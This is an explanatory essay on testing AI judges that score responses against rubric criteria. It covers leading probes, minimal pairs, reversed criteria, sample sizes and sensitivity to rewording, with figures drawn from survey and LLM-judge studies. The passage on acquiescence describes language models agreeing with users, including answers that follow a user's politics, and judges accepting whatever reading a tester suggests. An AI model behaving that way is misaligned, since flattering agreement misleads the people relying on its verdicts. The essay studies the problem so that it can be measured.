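People often accept a reading that an interviewer suggests. Conrad, Davis and colleagues measured this in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (2025) by suggesting readings that hardly anyone should have had. They wrote a leading and a neutral probe for each of 45 survey questions, and analysed interviews with 41 people who got leading probes and 26 who got neutral ones. One question asked how important it is that people are judged by their own actions and not their relatives'. The leading probe was "did you think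 primarily about the judgments of strangers?" and the neutral one was "who were you picturing doing the judging?"

On average, people agreed with the unlikely reading in 45.2% of leading probes. Those who got neutral probes gave it as their only reading 9.6% of the time and mentioned it alongside others another 13.2% of the time, so the unlikely readings were less rare than the researchers had planned. But even if everyone who mentioned one held it, leading probes roughly doubled the rate. Leading probes also hid the readings people did have, since people volunteered a different reading in only 13.3% of them, compared with 74.1% of neutral probes. Agreement was higher among people without a bachelor's degree (53%) than among those with one (31%).

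The task could explain some of the difference, because recognising an interpretation is easier than putting one into words. Conrad and colleagues think forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since the probe followed the question almost immediately.

Language models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. Gema and colleagues studied answers that followed the information a model had about the user's politics. This tendency is a bigger problem for someone testing a judge than for someone interviewing people, because some people resist a suggestion and others give in, so a larger sample at least includes both. A judge that tends to agree does so in every session, and asking it a hundred times makes the mistaken answer look more certain.

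A tester can measure the judge's tendency to agree by suggesting opposite readings in separate sessions. Suppose 20 sessions ask, "Does 'emergency care' here include a GP appointment?" and 20 more ask, "Does 'emergency care' here exclude a GP appointment?" A judge with a firm reading will say yes in one set and no in the other. If it says yes 15 times in the first set and 14 in the second, it is agreeing out of habit, and the tester learns nothing about how it reads the criterion. The tester can also suggest an absurd reading, as Conrad and colleagues did, such as that "emergency care" means only care given inside an ambulance. The share of sessions in which the judge agrees with the absurd reading is a rough baseline for its other answers.

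### Why each probe needs a fresh session

A probe can create the confusion it seems to uncover. In *Reaction to Kristen Miller's Cognitive Interviewing*, Conrad gives the example of a respondent who was asked how serious a threat AIDS is to a person's health and answered "extremely serious" without apparent difficulty. When the interviewer then asked what the question meant, the respondent said they were confused and that the answer might depend on a person's age and health. The interviewer can't tell afterward whether the respondent had been unsure all along or began to doubt a simple question only when asked to explain it.

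The tester can keep one probe from affecting the judge's answer to the next by giving each probe its own session. Without separate sessions, a question about symptoms would make the next answer more likely to mention symptoms. Probes about a term or a limit need the same material as a restatement. For probes about a verdict, the tester saves the conversation up to that verdict, makes a copy for each probe and adds one question to each copy. As with restatements, the answers are scored for accuracy in separate sessions.

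The tester can measure how much a probe affects the judge's scoring by running two sets of sessions on the development cases. In one set, the judge scores the cases as usual. In the other, the tester asks "What does 'emergency care' mean in this criterion?" before each case. If accuracy is higher in the second set, the judge can work out the right meaning but does not reliably use it unprompted, and adding a definition to the criterion may help.

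### How far to trust the answers people give

Survey researchers have tested whether probing finds real problems, with mixed results. In Conrad and Blair's (2004) study, *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, eight interviewers each interviewed five people about a questionnaire with 49 substantive questions. Four experienced interviewers probed as they normally did, while four junior ones followed a stricter method, probing only after a sign of trouble, such as a long silence or a changed answer. Four other people then listened to all 40 recordings and noted where they thought the respondent had a problem.

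Conrad and Blair measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When problems are rare, kappa can be low even though two people usually agree. Two listeners who each flag 10% of answers would agree 82% of the time by chance, so if they agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

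Across all the interviews, agreement between an interviewer and a listener on whether there was a problem at all had an average kappa of 0.31. The average was 0.38 for the stricter method and 0.24 for ordinary probing. The number of problems per question fell from 0.42 when one listener's report was enough to 0.09 when at least two had to agree, and to 0.004 when all four did.

The type of probe probably explains part of the gap between the methods. The experienced interviewers probed 4.2 times as often as the junior group, and 36% of their probes asked about a term the respondent had shown no sign of misunderstanding, compared with 5% of the junior group's. One interviewer asked what "just a family matter" meant after the respondent had sensibly paraphrased the whole question. A clumsy definition might reveal a misreading, or it might only show that terms are hard to define on demand. The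 two groups also differed in experience and education, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

Conrad and Blair's *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews* (2009) found that interviewers who probed beyond what people had said tended to see problems that most listeners did not. Listeners often disagreed about single answers, but they were fairly consistent about which questions most needed repair. A tester should likewise use probes to decide which criteria and terms to investigate, and should not treat one odd answer as enough to diagnose a problem.

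The stricter method needs adapting because an AI judge doesn't hesitate or fall silent. Signs that could justify a probe instead include a verdict that changes between identical runs, a rationale with no quotation for a required part, and a restatement that adds or drops something. As with rationales, two people should code the answers separately and calculate a separate kappa for these codes before relying on them.

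### Disagreement among pretesting methods

Other ways of testing questions don't provide a clear standard to check interviews against. *Evaluating Survey Questions* (Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau, 2012) summarises a 1994 study in which Presser and Blair repeatedly tested one questionnaire using conventional pretests, expert panels, cognitive interviews and behaviour coding (observers recording what interviewers and respondents do). Expert panels and behaviour coding gave more consistent results across trials than cognitive interviews did. Conventional pretests and behaviour coding found the most problems for interviewers, while expert panels and cognitive interviews found the most problems for data analysis. A later study was more reassuring about interviews. When two organisations interviewed people about the same questions, the shares of interviews with a problem correlated at 0.68.

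Yan and colleagues made a broader comparison, using 15 questions in five groups of three. The questions in each group were meant to measure the same thing, such as concern about diet. Four experts rated every question, and interviewers tested each one on about 15 people. Thousands of people also answered the questions in web surveys, which provided statistical measures, including validity, estimated from how well answers correlated with answers to a related question. The measures also included an error rate from latent class analysis, which infers misclassification from the pattern of answers to the three questions in a group. A computer program also predicted each question's quality from its form.

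| Measures compared | Correlation | Direction if both work |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in interviews and validity | −0.560 | Negative |
| Experts' ratings of badness and latent class error rate | 0.526 | Positive |
| Problems in interviews and latent class error rate | −0.570 | Positive |
| Problems in interviews and experts' ratings of badness | −0.408 | Positive |
| Experts' ratings of badness and predicted quality | 0.608 | Negative |

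Three of these five correlations have the wrong sign. With only 15 questions, all five are imprecise, and the fourth could easily be due to chance. The first is the most useful here because it links what people said in interviews to how well the questions worked in a real survey. It appeared even though the interviewers hardly agreed on which questions were troublesome. Among the three who did at least seven interviews each, the correlations were only 0.143 to 0.326.

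Yan and colleagues had deliberately damaged one question in each of two groups. Only interviews ranked the damaged question about neighbours as the worst of its three, but that ranking rested on about six of 15 people having trouble with it, compared with three or four for the others. No method identified the damaged question about reading books. Yan and colleagues recommend using several methods and adding direct measures of validity where possible. For a judge, the direct measure is whether its verdicts match the author's labels on cases chosen to separate one reading of the criterion from another. Such labelled cases are much cheaper to collect than a second survey.

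### Turning an answer into borderline cases

The judge's answer to a probing question, like its rationale, needs checking against its verdicts. If the judge says that "emergency care" covers any urgent contact with a health professional, the tester can write responses that fit this reading but that the criterion's author would reject, then see whether the judge credits them.

One way to probe the judge is to vary a single feature in small steps. The tester writes ten responses, each naming a different correct warning sign, and gives every response five alternative endings. The results below are invented.

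| Ending after the warning sign | Author's verdict | Responses the judge credits |
|---|---|---|
| "ask your pharmacist about it" | Not met | 0 of 10 |
| "see your GP this week" | Not met | 1 of 10 |
| "get a same-day appointment" | Not met | 4 of 10 |
| "seek urgent medical attention" | Not met | 9 of 10 |
| "go to the emergency department now" | Met | 10 of 10 |

This judge credits advice to seek urgent care, but not medical advice in general, while the author credits only advice to go to the emergency department. A random sample of headache responses might never reveal this difference, because most good ones recommend the emergency department and most bad ones recommend seeing a doctor. The author should label the new responses without knowing which reading each one is meant to test, and should add any surprising rulings to the decided cases.

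### Minimal pairs

To find out whether a judge responds to a feature, the tester can use a minimal pair, two responses that differ only in the feature the criterion is about. If the judge credits one and rejects the other, as the author would, the feature must have affected the verdict, unless the verdicts differed because of random variation between runs. Two unrelated responses can't show this, because they also differ in other ways, such as length and tone.

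| Feature | Meets the criterion | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | "If the pain was sudden and is your worst ever, go to the emergency department." | "If the pain is bothering you and you feel worried, go to the emergency department." |
| Instruction | "A stiff neck with a fever can mean meningitis. Go to hospital at once." | "A stiff neck with a fever can mean meningitis. Rest in a dark room." |
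| Link between the two | "Go to hospital at once if you have a stiff neck and a fever." | "Go to hospital at once if you are worried. Flu can cause a stiff neck and a fever." |

The last pair is the hardest. Its second response mentions a warning sign and includes an instruction to go to hospital, but never tells the user to go because of the sign. A judge that looks for the two parts separately will credit it. Further pairs can be based on the ways judges commonly over-credit responses, such as accepting half of a two-part criterion.

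A pair counts as correct only if both verdicts are correct, which makes the score much harder to inflate. A judge that credits every response gets half the individual verdicts right but no pairs, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. The tester should also include some pairs whose difference shouldn't matter, such as the same advice with and without a sympathetic opening sentence. Otherwise, a judge that changes its verdict after any edit could appear to have detected the relevant difference.

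### What happened when researchers reversed the response

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* includes a large experiment of this kind. It began with the finding that a classifier could often predict a judge's verdict on HealthBench from the criterion alone. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge may have been reacting to the criterion's wording and neglecting the response. But some criteria may also be harder to meet, which would make even a perfect judge predictable.

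To tell these explanations apart, the researchers had a small model, Mistral-7B, write two responses for each of 500 criteria, one to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored each response separately, and 493 of the pairs were usable.

| Judge's verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credits only the response written to satisfy the criterion | 186 | 37.7% |
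| Credits only the response written to violate it | 88 | 17.8% |
| Credits both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Credits neither | 112 | 22.7% |

Across all rows, the judge credited 59.4% of the responses written to satisfy a criterion and 39.6% of those written to violate it. This was only slightly better than flipping a coin for each response, which would get 25% of pairs right.

A judge that ignored the response would give the same verdict twice, so neglect can't explain the 88 pairs with exactly the wrong pattern. Randomness could, since the paper lists a sampling temperature of 1.0 for every query, and verdicts can change from run to run at that setting. The paper doesn't report how often repeated verdicts agreed. The pairs themselves could also be faulty, because meeting a physician's criterion can require medical knowledge that a model of Mistral-7B's size lacks. The researchers inspected the pairs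 by hand but don't report how many were wrong.

The paper tested a single judge of about seven billion parameters, which is not enough to support its claim that the findings do not reflect a limit of model capacity. Current models are far stronger. If GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 made errors at the rates found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, and their errors on the two halves of a pair were independent, they would get both halves right about 86% to 92% of the time. That study used different tasks, though, so the criterion's author needs to run minimal pairs on the judge that will do the scoring.

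### Reversing the criterion

When the same researchers reversed the criterion instead, the verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of pairs for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's. Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were rejections. The judge rejected Gemma's response under both versions of the criterion in 824 pairs and credited it under both in 8. For Llama's responses, the figures were 646 and 31.

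Some of those rejections may be correct, and how many depends on how Mistral-7B reversed the criteria. If it negated a criterion, exactly one version is true of any response, but if it replaced the criterion with its opposite, both versions can be false.

| Response to the headache question | "Tells the user when to seek emergency care" | "Does not tell the user when to seek emergency care" | "Tells the user not to seek emergency care" |
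|---|---|---|---|
| "If it was sudden and is your worst ever, go to hospital now." | Met | Not met | Not met |
| "Rest and drink plenty of water." | Not met | Met | Not met |
| "Don't go to hospital for a headache." | Not met | Met | Met |

With either kind of reversal, the judge makes an error if it credits a response under both versions. It did so in only 0.8% and 3.1% of pairs, but these low rates aren't evidence of careful reading, since a judge that rejects nearly everything would also achieve them. The experiment that reversed the response gives better evidence than the other that this judge was unreliable.

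An author who wants to try this should use negation and label every response under both versions. Even then, a judge that fails to change its verdict may have ignored the word "not", or it may have understood the word but chosen the wrong label, because "met" now means that the advice is missing. The judge's rationale can help show which happened. A negated criterion is also unusual to score, so poor results on it matter less than poor results on minimal pairs under the criterion's real wording.

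### How many cases to use

Suppose the judge agrees with the author on 31 of 40 borderline cases, or 77.5%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates compatible with that result. For a proportion $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With these numbers, the interval runs from about 62% to 88%. This score could come from a judge that is wrong on more than a third of such cases or from one that is wrong on an eighth. The interval applies only to borderline cases. The tester chose them to be difficult, so the judge's error rate on ordinary responses is probably much lower. Estimating that rate requires a sample of real responses.

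Discovering that a misreading exists takes a different calculation. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, let $p$ be the share of interviews in which a problem occurs and $d$ the chance of noticing it when it does. The probability of observing the problem at least once in $n$ interviews is then

$$P = 1 - (1 - d\,p)^n$$

If a misreading affects 5% of cases and the tester always notices it, testing 60 independent cases will reveal it with probability $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. A tester who finds no misreading in 60 cases therefore can't rule out one that affects almost 5% of cases.

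A tester rarely notices every occurrence of a misreading. Blair and Conrad point out that people who don't understand a question tend to get stuck, which an interviewer can see, while people who misunderstand it answer as if nothing were wrong. A judge's misreading can also be hard to notice when the verdict is correct, as with "how soon" in the rationale about going to hospital straight away. If the tester notices only 40% of occurrences, the probability of finding the misreading in 60 cases falls to 70%, and the tester needs 149 cases to bring it back to 95%.

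Studies with people usually use small samples. *The Serendiptionnaire* used 27 interviews in three rounds of nine and revised its questions after each round. A round of nine has an 87% chance of including at least one person with a problem that affects a fifth of respondents, but a 37% chance if the problem affects a twentieth. In a simulation with real interviews, Blair and Conrad found that larger samples consistently revealed serious problems that small ones missed.

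Both the frequency and the severity of a problem matter. Blair and Conrad define severity as the size of the error each time the problem occurs. In their example, a survey asks "Do you own a car?" and means to include small trucks. Some people will think trucks don't count, but their answer will be wrong only if they own a truck and no car. Similarly, reading "when" as "how soon" changes the verdict only on responses that include a warning sign without urgency, or urgency without a warning sign. Each changed verdict shifts the score by half of the headache rubric's total weight.

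Running one case 60 times measures how consistent the judge is on that case, but it can't replace running 60 different cases. If a misreading depends on something in the response, such as the phrase "urgent medical attention", a case picked at random has a 5% chance of containing that trigger. If the trigger is absent, none of the 60 runs will reveal the misreading, and if it is present, the later runs will mostly repeat what the first one showed.

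Near-copies cause a milder version of the same problem. The author's 100 development cases are responses to only 20 questions. If a misreading depends entirely on the user's question, such as one that arises only when the user mentions a child, those cases provide just 20 independent chances to see it. The probability of catching a misreading that affects 5% of questions is then 64%, compared with over 99% for 100 unrelated cases. An author looking for rare misreadings should collect more questions before collecting more responses to each.

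## Telling a misreading from sensitivity to wording

A judge that gets borderline cases wrong may have misread the criterion. Or its verdicts might change whenever the tester reruns the same prompt, or rearranges the criterion's wording without changing its meaning. In the last two cases, an author who rewrites the criterion to correct a misreading is fixing the wrong problem. A single changed verdict can't show which explanation is right, so the tester has the judge score the same cases under several versions of the criterion.

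| Version of the criterion | What a changed verdict could mean |
|---|---|
| The author's wording, run a second time | Random variation |
| "From the response, the user learns when to seek emergency care." | Random variation, or sensitivity to surface form |
| "The response tells the user which symptoms call for emergency care." | Either of those, or the judge takes "when" to mean something other than symptoms |
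| "The response tells the user when to see a doctor." | A proper reaction to a different criterion |

Each version adds one possible explanation to those above it, so the tester has to work down the list in order.

### Random variation on the same prompt

Judges contradict themselves more often than their confident rationales suggest. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that question. The rate varied widely between easy and hard questions. It was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other on the median question, but above 20% on 28% of questions.

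Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, so the rate on ordinary responses is probably lower. Some of the changes may come from a preference for whichever answer came first rather than from chance, because the experiment shuffled the order of the answers between runs.

Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model samples its output) to zero made the judges more consistent but not perfectly so. On average, it took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

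Yagubyan also tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten of the questions, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. Some of those changes may not be due to the wording, because each majority came from only 20 runs. If a judge is close to evenly split on a question, two batches of 20 runs with the same prompt can produce different majorities. Measuring the effect of wording requires subtracting the rate at which the majority changes between batches with the same prompt.

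### Subtracting the judge's own noise

The tester runs each wording twice on every case and averages the judge's repeat agreement over the two wordings. Agreement across wordings is the share of cases on which a run of one wording matches a run of the other. The difference is the effect of rewording:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{across}} - A_{\text{repeat}}$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that rewording changes more verdicts than rerunning the prompt does, and the size of $\Delta$ measures the extra change due to rewording.

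A short calculation shows what this measures. For one response, let $a$ be the probability that the judge says "met" under the first wording and $b$ the probability under the second. Then

$$\Delta = ab + (1-a)(1-b) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a^2 + (1-a)^2 + b^2 + (1-b)^2\right] = -(a-b)^2$$

If a judge always credits the response under one wording and never under the other, $\Delta$ is $-1$. If the probability of credit falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the judge's usual verdict also reverses, but $\Delta$ is only $-0.04$. Noise in the verdicts therefore makes a judge look less sensitive to wording than it is. Because the true value of $\Delta$ can't be above zero, almost any judge will show a negative $\Delta$ with enough data, and the useful question is whether it is far enough below zero to matter.

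### What JudgeSense found

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is the largest study to use this subtraction. Its benchmark has 880 items from existing human-labelled datasets, covering four tasks. Each of 25 judges received every item, unchanged, under two instructions meant to ask the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

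Take Claude Opus 4.7, which rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating under both wordings 73.6% of the time, so 66 ratings changed. Its repeat agreement was 91.6%, so about 21 would have changed without any rewording:

$$0.736 - 0.916 = -0.180$$

Rewording accounts for the remaining 45 or so changes, or 18% of the summaries (95% confidence interval 12.8% to 23.6%). This judge ran at its provider's default temperature because it doesn't accept an explicit setting, while the other 24 judges ran at zero.

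On the same task, a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash had an agreement of 0.628 across wordings and a repeat agreement of 0.630, which gives $\Delta = -0.002$. This judge contradicts itself on 37% of identical prompts, which leaves little agreement for rewording to reduce. A $\Delta$ near zero therefore doesn't show that wording hardly affects it. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result when repeat agreement is below 0.90. They adopted this rule after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the entire effect. The rule excluded 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task for which they had enough data.

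The rule is biased because it selects results using one of the two numbers being subtracted. Without it, the average difference falls from 0.181 to 0.158 for coherence and rises from 0.034 to 0.039 for relevance, while the averages for the other two tasks barely change.

| Task | Possible answers | Judges (vendors) | Average cost of rewording | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 (6) | 0.181 | Yes |
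| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 24 (8) | 0.057 | Yes |
| Choose the better response | A or B | 20 (7) | 0.045 | No |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 24 (8) | 0.034 | No |

The last column uses a threshold of 0.02, below which Bellibatlu and colleagues consider an effect too small to matter in practice. They set this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. All four tasks clear it if each judge counts as independent evidence. But seven of the 25 judges come from one vendor, and models from the same vendor share training data and methods, so they are likely to share sensitivities. When the analysis groups judges by vendor, only coherence and factual accuracy still clear the threshold. Preference narrowly misses it after a correction for testing four tasks at once.

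Most of the difference between coherence and the other tasks comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ratings to switch between. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" (4 or 5) and "low", the share of extra changed verdicts fell to 0.074. An author whose criteria are either met or not met should therefore expect a share nearer to 0.06 than to 0.18, or about six in every 100. A two-way verdict can also hide a change, because a judge can become less confident that a criterion is met and still return "met".

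The test has to use the same set-up as training. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both through a direct connection and inside an agent harness, a program that sent it the items in batches of 50. On coherence, agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560 inside the harness, but agreement across repeated runs of the same wording fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684. The gap between the two, which measures the effect of rewording, therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the judge was less reliable in the harness.

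### Whether the two wordings mean the same

*JudgeSense* depends on the two instructions in each of its 40 pairs asking for the same judgement, and nobody independently checked that they do. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to confirm that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers, ask in the same direction and name the same quality. They also had models compare the meanings, and the models agreed unanimously, but they discarded that result because the check had relied on the program that generated the pairs. If a judge takes "accurate" to be slightly stricter than "factually correct", some of the measured sensitivity to wording is a response to a difference in meaning.

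This is less of a worry for coherence, because all five instructions use that word or "coherent" and define 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent. The largest loss was on this task, whose wordings leave the least room for a difference in meaning.

An earlier version of the benchmark included a pair of instructions that weren't equivalent. One asked whether a text contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant elsewhere, and a judge that answered both questions correctly counted as inconsistent. The mistake became apparent because every judge appeared to change its verdicts at almost the same rate. When that happens, the rewording is a more likely cause than the judges.

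Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, checked more carefully that their rewrites kept the original meaning. Their judges read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had acted safely. The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways that should not change its meaning: they restructured sentences, replaced words with others of the same force ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), and moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked each rewrite on six points, including scope, exceptions and who bears the burden of proof. A tester could use the same checklist when rewording a criterion.

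The second half of the test deliberately changed the policy from strict to lenient. This was necessary because a judge that ignored the policy altogether would pass the first half perfectly. Equivalent rewrites of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate at which verdicts changed when the same prompt was repeated. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", as it should.

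In Weng and colleagues' results, the smallest effect of a real change is more than three times the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges react to both with comparable strength and can't tell them apart. They also report that 18% to 43% of changed verdicts under equivalent rewrites were on cases that human annotators had found clear. But the figure was 31% for a stronger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, even though equivalent rewrites caused no extra changes in its verdicts. This suggests that the measure partly counts random variation.

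For the emergency-care criterion, the version about seeing a doctor serves the same purpose as the lenient policy. It should change the verdict on "see your GP if the headache lasts a week" from "not met" to "met". If the judge's verdicts hardly change, the judge isn't using the criterion, and stable verdicts under rewording don't show that it understands the criterion. Reversing the criterion is a similar test, though a response can fail both a criterion and its opposite.

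### Renumbering the scale

Renumbering a rubric's levels changes its form with almost no risk to its meaning. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, changed "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent" and reversed the rest of the scale to match. On a five-point scale, they converted each reversed score $s$ back with $6 - s$ and checked whether it matched the original score. They also ran the original version twice to measure agreement between repeated runs. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks.

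In 34 of the 35 combinations, renumbering changed more scores than running the original again, and in 30 the difference was above 0.02. The raw agreement rates would have been misleading. These are two of the judges on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings:

| Judge | Agreement after renumbering | Repeat agreement | Cost of renumbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.808 | 0.977 | 0.169 |
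| GPT-5.4 | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.042 |

Without the subtraction, the two judges look equally affected. With it, the effect is four times as large for Gemma as for GPT-5.4. Kim and colleagues go too far in treating GPT-5.4 as the more faithful reader of the rubric, because its repeat agreement is below 0.90, and the rule in *JudgeSense* would leave its result uninterpreted. Its measured effect may be small partly because noise is hiding a larger one. The result for Gemma is much more secure, because Gemma almost always repeats its own scores but gave a different score to about one summary in five when only the numbers changed.

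Renumbering is also a harsher test than ordinary rewording, because a scale on which 1 is best goes against a strong convention. The nearest equivalent in a rubric of yes-or-no criteria is a penalty, where "met" counts against the response. Judges may make mistakes on penalties for the same reason, although Kim and colleagues didn't test yes-or-no verdicts. For scales, they suggest scoring in both directions and averaging the results. This improved agreement with human ratings of individual responses in 13 of 14 combinations, mostly by small amounts, but required twice as many runs.

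### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

An author may also want to know whether trivial changes, such as a typo in a rubric, matter. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, compared an original prompt with three edited copies. One had character errors in five prominent words, one had three extra line breaks, and one had synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. They left out full rephrasing because they consider a rephrased prompt a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. On that view, *JudgeSense* compares two different instruments.

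Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates a response's quality from the effect of the prompt. In the graded response model, the probability that response $j$ scores at least $k$ under prompt version $p$ is

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\right)}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the response's quality, which is the same for every version of the prompt. The other two terms belong to the version: $\alpha_p$ is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality a response needs to have an even chance of scoring $k$ or more.

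Choi and colleagues calculate two numbers from the fitted model. For each version, they measure how much quality varies among responses with the same score. The first number, the coefficient of variation $C_V$, is how much this variation differs between versions, relative to its average. They accept values up to 0.10. The second number, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between responses rather than uncertainty in the estimates. It should be at least 0.70.

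None of the seven judges met both standards on all 20 criteria. GPT-4o did so on six. The two numbers can also point in opposite directions:

| Judge and criterion | $C_V$ | $\rho$ | Meets both standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, relevance of a summary | 0.05 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B, whether a reply is understandable | 0.03 | 0.53 | No, stable but poor at separating responses |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether a generated image fits its instructions | 1.32 | 0.94 | No, separates responses but changes with small edits |

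More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o judged whether a reply sounded natural, they lowered $C_V$ from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking for reasoning as well lowered it to 0.01. But asking GPT-4o-mini for reasoning raised its $C_V$ on all five criteria in that test.

There are two reasons to interpret these results cautiously. The method compares four versions of a prompt without running any of them twice, so $C_V$ includes whatever random variation remains at temperature zero. The method can also miss a change in strictness. If a typo made the judge lower every score by one point, the same responses would still be grouped together and $C_V$ would be close to zero. For a criterion with a pass mark, subtracting repeat agreement is simpler and detects such a change.

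### Fixing one interpretation in advance

If a judge interprets the rubric afresh each time, one remedy is to settle the interpretation once and reuse it. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a three-stage system called RULERS. A model first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist. The judge then applies the checklist and quotes evidence from the text. Finally, a statistical step uses 200 labelled examples to adjust the scores to match how human raters use the scale.

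In a test of sensitivity to wording, GPT-4o-mini scored essays, summaries and other texts from four datasets using three versions of each rubric: the original, one with the score levels in reverse order, and one with different wording. The reworded version changed "crystal clear and completely logical" to "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning", for example. Agreement with human scores stayed fairly steady across versions under RULERS and varied more under methods that gave the judge the raw rubric. The difference was smaller on the dataset with the simplest rubric. The paper describes these results in a chart and in words, without exact figures.

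It does give figures for removing the fixed checklist, using a version of kappa to measure agreement with human scores. Agreement fell on all four datasets, for example from 0.708 to 0.677 on argumentative essays and from 0.614 to 0.548 on short texts written from data. The uncertainty is too large to be confident in either of these drops by itself.

The last stage may explain much of the stability under rewording, because it adjusts scores towards the same human distribution whichever rubric the judge reads. This would cancel a general shift towards strictness or leniency. Hong and colleagues noticed a weaker version of this effect in another method that adjusts scores afterwards. Agreement with human scores can also stay steady while individual verdicts change, since a judge can correct some errors and make as many new ones.

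Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague rubric stays vague after the system turns it into a fixed checklist. A misreading is a greater danger for the rubric's author, because if the first stage takes "when" to mean "how soon", the checklist will consistently apply that misreading to every response.

### Five wordings and a comparison with people

People also change their answers when the instructions change, so it helps to know whether AI judges are any worse. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested six families of judging prompts, using the original and four rephrasings of each, with five models and 12 datasets, for a total of 825 experimental conditions. It used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, to measure agreement.

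When the models ran one fixed prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table, though the text gives 0.24. Ten human annotators given the same varied instructions reached 0.80. The drop varied greatly between tasks. Kappa was still 0.69 for judging whether an answer is supported by its source, but it was 0.26 for judging the overall quality of a dialogue reply.

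Rewording could even change which model ranked first. Between wordings, 43.3% of rank positions differed on factual questions, and none did on one set of dialogues. Yet correlation with human ratings hardly changed, and on each of the three datasets with public ratings, the best wording beat the original by no more than 0.02. A developer who checks only that correlation would conclude that wording doesn't matter, even though it changes many of the individual verdicts a policy learns from.

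Unlike Bellibatlu and colleagues, Subasic and colleagues had people rate whether the wordings described the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for real differences. In one prompt, the criterion is whether a response is "understandable", and in its rephrasing, whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense paragraph that makes sense on a second reading passes the first and arguably fails the second. A judge that changes its verdict between the two is reading carefully, but Subasic and colleagues count the change as instability.

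Such differences probably don't explain all of the fall in kappa, because the fall is so large and people given the same wordings agreed much more closely. But the yes-or-no results are hard to interpret, because kappa was only about 0.21 even though the original wording matched the majority verdict of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. An author should measure the effect of wording on their own criterion rather than rely on either figure.

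### Whether the scoring method creates the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording reported for language models comes from how benchmarks score answers rather than from the models. Many benchmarks look for an exact string or compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options. A reworded prompt can lead a model to express the same correct answer differently, and these methods then mark it wrong.

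One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. It scored the answers both by the usual rigid methods and with a judge model that decided whether each answer matched the correct one. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under the rigid methods, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, which is impossible for 12 templates with that standard deviation and may be a misprint for 0.017.) The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates was 0.30 with the rigid methods and 0.92 with the judge.

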